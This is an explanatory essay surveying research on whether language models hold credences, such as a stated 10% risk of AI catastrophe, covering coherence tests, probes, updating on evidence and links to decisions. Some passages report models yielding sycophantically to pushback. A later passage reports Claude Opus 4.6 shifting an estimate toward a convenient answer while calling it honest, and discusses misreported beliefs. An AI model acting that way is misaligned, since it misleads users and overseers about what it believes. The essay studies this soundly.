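A credence is a degree of belief, so a model needs more to have a credence than to have a belief. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean that it literally has a mental state of the kind people have. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can use a model's internal state to predict, better than chance, whether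 a sentence the model is reading is true. This shows that the state contains information about truth, but not that the model believes the sentence to some degree.

Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual measurements would reveal a credence if one existed. A stated number is a random draw, and the spread of repeated answers depends on sampling settings that the user can change without changing the model. Token probabilities apply to words rather than claims, so if a model assigns 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious rule for combining the two into one degree of belief.

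They accept that unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1 would avoid the distortion from settings. They still object that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect a credence even then.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

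| Requirement | What it means | Applied to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled facts the model should know | Only other subjects can provide the test questions |
| Coherence | It roughly follows the rules of logic and probability, and rephrasing doesn't change it | Researchers can check this directly |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects | A method developed on facts about cities must also work on forecasts |
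| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Altering the state should alter advice about AI risk |

Some researchers look for beliefs inside the model, partly because the usual way to get honest estimates from people is to pay them for accuracy. A model can't receive the money, and money may not motivate it. These researchers explicitly exclude claims such as "AI will surpass human intelligence within the next decade" from tests of accuracy because such claims are too unsettled.

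Reading a belief from a model's internal state is hard too. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes, small programs trained to tell from that state whether a sentence is true. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

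Critics can reasonably ask whether people would pass such tests. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts an audience member objecting to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. Since people don't fully meet any of these standards, it makes more sense to ask how far a model meets them than whether it meets them perfectly.

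Most researchers can see only a model's answers, so they need tests that work from the outside. If "10%" expresses a credence, then

- the number should recur when the wording and context change but the event doesn't;
- it should fit the model's answers to related questions;
- it should move when the model gets evidence, but not when a user merely objects;
- it should guide the model's other judgments and choices.

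The third test goes beyond Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, which deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time.

### Stability across wordings

Sending a model the same prompt many times can't show whether its answer depends on the wording. In a hypothetical group of models, each has an underlying estimate, the average of its answers across all reasonable wordings of the question. These estimates have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points (a variance of 21). Any particular wording also shifts each model's answer by a different amount, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 6 points (a variance of 36).

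Suppose model A's underlying estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is 12% and model B's is 8%. If the wording of a question lowers A's answer by 6 points and raises B's by 6, A answers 6% and B answers 14%. B's answer is then more than twice A's, even though B's underlying estimate is lower.

If a researcher uses k wordings and averages the answers, the share of the variance that comes from underlying estimates is

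21 / (21 + 36/k)

The table's last column gives the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher average also has the higher underlying estimate. The calculation assumes that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve.

| Number of wordings | Share from underlying estimates | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 71% |
| 4 | 70% | 82% |
| 10 | 85% | 88% |
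| 20 | 92% | 91% |

Comparing two models using only one wording of the question is only moderately better than tossing a coin. Asking each model a thousand times with that wording wouldn't help, because model A's answer would be about 6 points too low every time. The reliability of 0.85 that Kauk reports for an average of five answers is therefore no evidence that the estimates would stay about the same if the question were reworded.

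The estimates in Kauk's survey also have a variance of about 21, but they all came from one wording, so that figure includes the models' reactions to it. If those reactions made up the same share of the variance as in the invented group, the underlying estimates would have a variance of about 8, and the models would differ even less than they appear to. A wording that raised every model's answer by the same amount would not change their order, but it would raise the survey's median above 10%.

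The reasoning a model writes before answering can also change the number. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, such as whether a player in a game was secretly the villain. They then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning it had written.

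In these experiments, a model partly formed its estimate as it reasoned. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another. On extinction, Kauk found that more reasoning hardly changed the average estimate, but individual runs could still have shifted a lot in opposite directions.

### Coherence with related answers

Extinction and permanent disempowerment without extinction can't both happen, so the probability of either must be the sum of their probabilities. If a model gives 6% for AI-caused extinction, 5% for disempowerment without extinction, and 8% for either outcome, its answers are inconsistent, because the first two add up to 11%.

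Anyone who could bet at those odds would make money whatever happened. They would sell a claim that pays $1 if extinction occurs for 6 cents and a similar claim on disempowerment for 5 cents, and buy a claim on either outcome for 8 cents. If one of the outcomes occurred, they would pay out $1 and receive $1. They would keep 3 cents in every case, or 1 cent for each of the three $1 claims. (Nobody would be left to collect after an extinction, but the test needs only the arithmetic.)

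A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti states that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the theorem to measure incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit,

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

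Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against it). Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The result also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. In the example the distance is 0.01, and moving each answer by one percentage point, to 5%, 4% and 9%, makes them coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall within various ranges, using a separate session for each question. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one of them by an average of 20 percentage points. An error of that size would make almost any estimate of extinction risk uninformative, while GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.2 points is trivial.

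Even GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make its answers ten times as incoherent. Naming the company or quoting a news headline about it also made its answers less coherent, although that information might have helped the forecast.

A model can also look coherent because its earlier answers are in the conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue, but that their answers from separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability. Separate conversations are the better test, because a model that has just written "10% for extinction" can get 90% for survival by subtraction, whether or not it has a belief.

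More capable models tend to give more coherent probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break rules of logic and probability less often. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the more coherent models were usually also more accurate. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain of an absurd outcome.

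The test would be easy to apply to catastrophe. A researcher could ask about extinction by 2050, by 2100 and at any time, about disempowerment, and about survival, each in a new conversation. Kauk's survey doesn't provide the data for this because it covered only one event. A model that failed badly would have no single credence behind its answers, but passing wouldn't show that a model has one, because it might just be good at keeping familiar figures consistent.

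### Evidence and pushback

Under Bayes' rule, stronger evidence should change a probability more. If a model puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and is then told of an event that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, its odds should double from 1:9 to 2:9, or a probability of about 18%.

Suppose a user replies, "I think you're wrong, it must be much higher," and gives no reason. An anonymous person's disagreement is very weak evidence, so the estimate should stay close to 10%. If the news raises the model's estimate to 11% and the user's reply raises it to 30%, the estimate depends more on the user's approval than on the evidence, which is called sycophancy.

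*BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to separate the two. It asks a model for its initial probability, uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the updated probability should be, and compares that with the model's actual answer, including when the prompt invites sycophancy. It calls the elicited probabilities "beliefs" but does not assume that they match anything inside the model.

Models have trouble updating on evidence even without social pressure. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that answered without reasoning didn't update accurately, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the exact answer. *OptimismBench* gave five models series of scenarios in which the evidence should move the probability steadily in one direction. The models' probabilities moved the wrong way at least once in 27% to 47% of tests, depending on the model. The same models made the simpler mistake of rating two events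 together as more probable than one of them alone in only 0% to 10% of tests.

These models may therefore have learned the fixed rules of probability better than how to weigh evidence. Someone reciting a memorised 10% would show a similar pattern, because they could keep the number consistent with simple arithmetic but would adjust it poorly in response to news.

The best recent study of how models respond to pushback covers facts rather than forecasts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) starts from the idea that two beliefs can be equally strong but not equally secure. A model might give the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is easier to dislodge.

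They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief) / (number of all statements x)

where x runs over every other statement in the test that the model accepts or leaves open. They estimated the probabilities with probes in 12 models, on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Then they challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

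That is decent evidence that some answers have more support inside a model than others, and that the difference affects how the model behaves under pressure. The measure needs care when applied to extinction forecasts. A credence of 10% implies a belief that AI will probably not destroy humanity, and researchers could check whether that belief persists when the model considers other claims it accepts. But some of those claims, such as that companies are racing each other, ought to weaken the belief, so a forecast that stayed perfectly stable would be flawed.

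Claude 3 Opus showed something like this fault in 2024, when it barely changed its total after a user made a good point about one factor in its calculation.

A proper test would give a model the same objection with and without a supporting argument. It could also show whether Kimi K2.5 lowered its estimate in Opper's debate because of the other models' arguments or simply because they disagreed with it.

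### From stated risk to decisions

Someone who sincerely puts the chance of rain at 90% usually takes an umbrella. A model's advice and choices can likewise be evidence of its credences.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) compared six models and 100 people on three simulated tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each task, the participant first rated the risk and then chose between more and less cautious actions. Higher ratings generally went with more cautious choices.

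Most models were also consistent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar risk ratings, it made the same choice at least 99% of the time in every task. Grok 4 did so only 66% of the time in the patient task and 78% in the drone task.

Across all six models, the order from most to least cautious in the drone task was not significantly related to the order in the other two tasks. Grok 4 was the least cautious model in the drone task but the most cautious in the other two. The other five kept the same order in all three tasks, but the team excluded Grok 4 after seeing its results, so this agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than if the exclusion had been planned in advance.

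A bigger weakness of the design as a test of belief is that a model that has just rated a risk as high can choose the cautious action simply to match what it wrote. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

The test by Yamin and colleagues has two parts. A model's choices should shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises, and that probability should reflect all the model's information relevant to the decision. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease but orders tests for only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model has information that its 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues found such information across four medical settings, but only a little in the strongest models.

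Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that some models have something like credences. They gave nine models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, using an equation of this form for each decision:

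log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(z / (1 − z))

Here p is the probability that the model chooses to act, while a and b describe how it responds to that prompt. If the model has no consistent view of a case, no value of z will predict its answers.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's answers about probability, then used it to predict in which of two cases the model was more likely to act. For the most capable models, these predictions scored about 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. In the best models, the single stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power. The weaker models' answers were much less consistent with each other.

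Some decision prompts stated how costly each mistake would be. If missing a real danger is r times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act when the probability is above

t = 1 / (r + 1)

For r of 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are about 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12% should therefore recommend a precaution when r is 9 or 19 and advise against it when r is 2 or 4. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the correct thresholds whether the prompt described the decision as a cutoff, a set of costs or a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting on a bet.

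Some studies found a weaker match between models' stated beliefs and their actions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often describe their uncertainty accurately but didn't act on it, even when mistakes carried severe penalties. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that models' stated beliefs and their moves did not always agree in a chess variant with hidden information. It also cites work that found similar contradictions when models placed bets, used tools or faced a user's challenge.

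The disagreement may come partly from the models and partly from the tasks. Judging a patient from a list of symptoms is different from judging whether one's own answer is reliable. A model can therefore have usable credences in one area but not in another, so success with kidney disease doesn't show that it has a credence about extinction.

Smolin and Wilder's method would also need adapting, because it relies on hundreds of cases with different probabilities, and AI catastrophe is a single case. Researchers could instead vary the scenario, such as the deadline, the safety rules or the number of competing companies, and check whether a model's stated risk predicts the precautions it recommends in each version.

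### Agreement between models

Even without such experiments, people argue about whether the existing answers express beliefs. One argument starts from Kauk's main result:

1. Models from 33 developers mostly put the risk close to 10%.
2. A shared belief is the best explanation for such close agreement.
3. So the models believe that the risk is about 10%.

The second premise is the weak one, because similar training can lead models to give the same answer without any belief behind it. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both answered 4 every time they were asked to roll a die, but this doesn't show that they believe dice favour 4. Disagreement doesn't rule out belief either, since AI researchers sincerely hold estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that range from 0% to 100%.

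Dies and colleagues found that different models tended to have the same unusually secure and unusually fragile beliefs. This looks more like shared understanding than a shared phrase, but they caution that some of the similarity could come from testing every model with the same statements and the same kind of probe. A single model that answered 10% across twenty wordings and acted accordingly would be better evidence of belief than 241 models that gave the same answer to one wording.

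### An echo of human text

The opposite argument uses the likely source of the number:

1. The model's 10% comes from what people have written about AI risk.
2. To repeat a number from other people's writing is not to believe it.
3. So the 10% doesn't express a belief of the model.

The first premise is probably at least largely true. The second is too strong, because people get most of their beliefs from others. Few people have checked the distance to the Sun, but anyone who has read it in a reliable book can believe it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues similarly that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and that knowledge is a kind of belief.

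A better version of the argument is that belief aims at truth, whereas training rewards a model for predicting text. *Are language models rational?* describes truth as the special standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective even if everyone shares it. But a prediction that the next words will be "about 10%" succeeds if people write those words, even if the real risk is 1%.

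Herrmann and Levinstein make a good case that a model trained to predict text might still track the truth, because doing so helps it predict. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction rather than truth, yet people track the truth because it is useful. The argument works well for capital cities, where most writing is accurate, but less well for extinction, because the training text contains opinions about the answer but not the answer itself.

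A person who has read only those opinions can still form a belief. A number that repeats those opinions can therefore also express a belief, depending on what the model does with it afterwards, but it isn't independent evidence about the risk.

### The assistant and the model

A third argument accepts that the number may express a belief but denies that the belief is the model's:

1. Post-training teaches a model to write as a particular character, a helpful assistant.
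2. The same model can write as other characters, who would give other numbers.
3. A statement made in a role expresses the character's belief and not the performer's.
4. So the 10% belongs to the assistant and not to the model.

A reader can easily confirm the second premise by asking a chatbot to answer as a committed pessimist. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and that their beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. A user who opens with a gloomy story about AI may therefore get an answer that the model gives as part of the story.

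But the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor has opinions apart from the role and a model may not. If it has none, the role isn't hiding a truer answer. If the assistant gives a steady number that fits its other answers and guides its advice, then it has a belief in the sense that matters to someone who takes that advice.

Smolin and Wilder point out that a belief might belong to the trained model, to the model in one conversation, or to the model in a particular role. If it belongs to the role, "Claude thinks the risk is 10%" is a claim about Claude as its developer normally presents it. The same model in another company's app, with different instructions, might be a different believer. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions under several system prompts and checking whether the answers remain coherent within each role.

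### Answers that serve an interest

The last argument uses the experiments on bias:

1. Some models' estimates shift when their maker's name or a good cause is at stake.
2. A belief depends on evidence and not on what the believer would like to be true.
3. So a number that shifts in this way doesn't express a belief.

The second premise describes ideal belief. People who own shares in a company often expect it to do well, usually sincerely. A belief shaped by wishful thinking is less reasonable, but it is still a belief. Most of the shifts in the forecasts that Betley and colleagues studied were also only a few percentage points, and a number can reflect a credence while containing a small bias.

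A harder question is whether the bias changes the belief or only the answer. In one run of the giraffe bet, a good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million spots. According to a summary of its reasoning, it first estimated 54 million, then about 53, 48 and 41 million, and finally 36 million. It lowered the total mostly by reducing its guess for the number of spots per giraffe, while asserting that its answer was honest.

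That could be wishful thinking, with the model believing each guess when it gives it. Or 54 million could be its real estimate and 36 million a convenient answer. A researcher could test this by continuing the conversation with a task that depends on the number but not on the donation, such as calculating how many stickers would cover every spot. An answer based on 36 million would suggest that the estimate had changed, and one based on 54 million that the model had misreported it.

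### No belief, an unstable belief or a misreported one

Each of the three explanations for a model's "10%" predicts a different pattern of answers.

| | New wording | Related questions | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | The number follows the wording | Answers fit only when the model can see its earlier ones | Unrelated to the number |
| Unstable belief | The number changes between conversations | Answers fit within each conversation | Follow the number in that conversation |
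| Misreported belief | The number may stay the same | Stated answers may fit one another | Follow a different number |

Smolin and Wilder's results make it hard to argue that the most capable models never have anything like a belief. On extinction, the little evidence available suggests they more likely have no belief or an unstable one. An unstable belief would explain why Claude Opus 4.6 defended both 26–50% and 10% in Opper's exercises, but so would a habit of justifying whichever option it had picked.

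Misreporting is the hardest to detect, because asking the model again just produces another report. A report is useful only if the model has some access to its own states, which research on introspection investigates. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. This suggests some private access, because the other models should have done equally well if general knowledge of how language models behave were enough.

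Lindsey's experiments are a more direct test, because the experimenter knew what had changed inside the model, but the models detected the change only some of the time. Neither result shows that a model can detect its own credence about the distant future. Keeling and Street also warn that a model trained to imitate human language will produce human-sounding reports about its inner states whether or not it has access to them.

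Researchers could test this for risk estimates by training a model to act on a probability they have chosen. The training data could contain hundreds of decisions that make sense only for someone who puts the danger of some fictional technology at 30%, without stating that figure. They would then ask the model how dangerous the technology is. Since models can describe some habits they learned in training, it might answer near 30%. If it answered 10% but kept acting as if the danger were 30%, its stated risk would be a poor guide to the risk it acts on.
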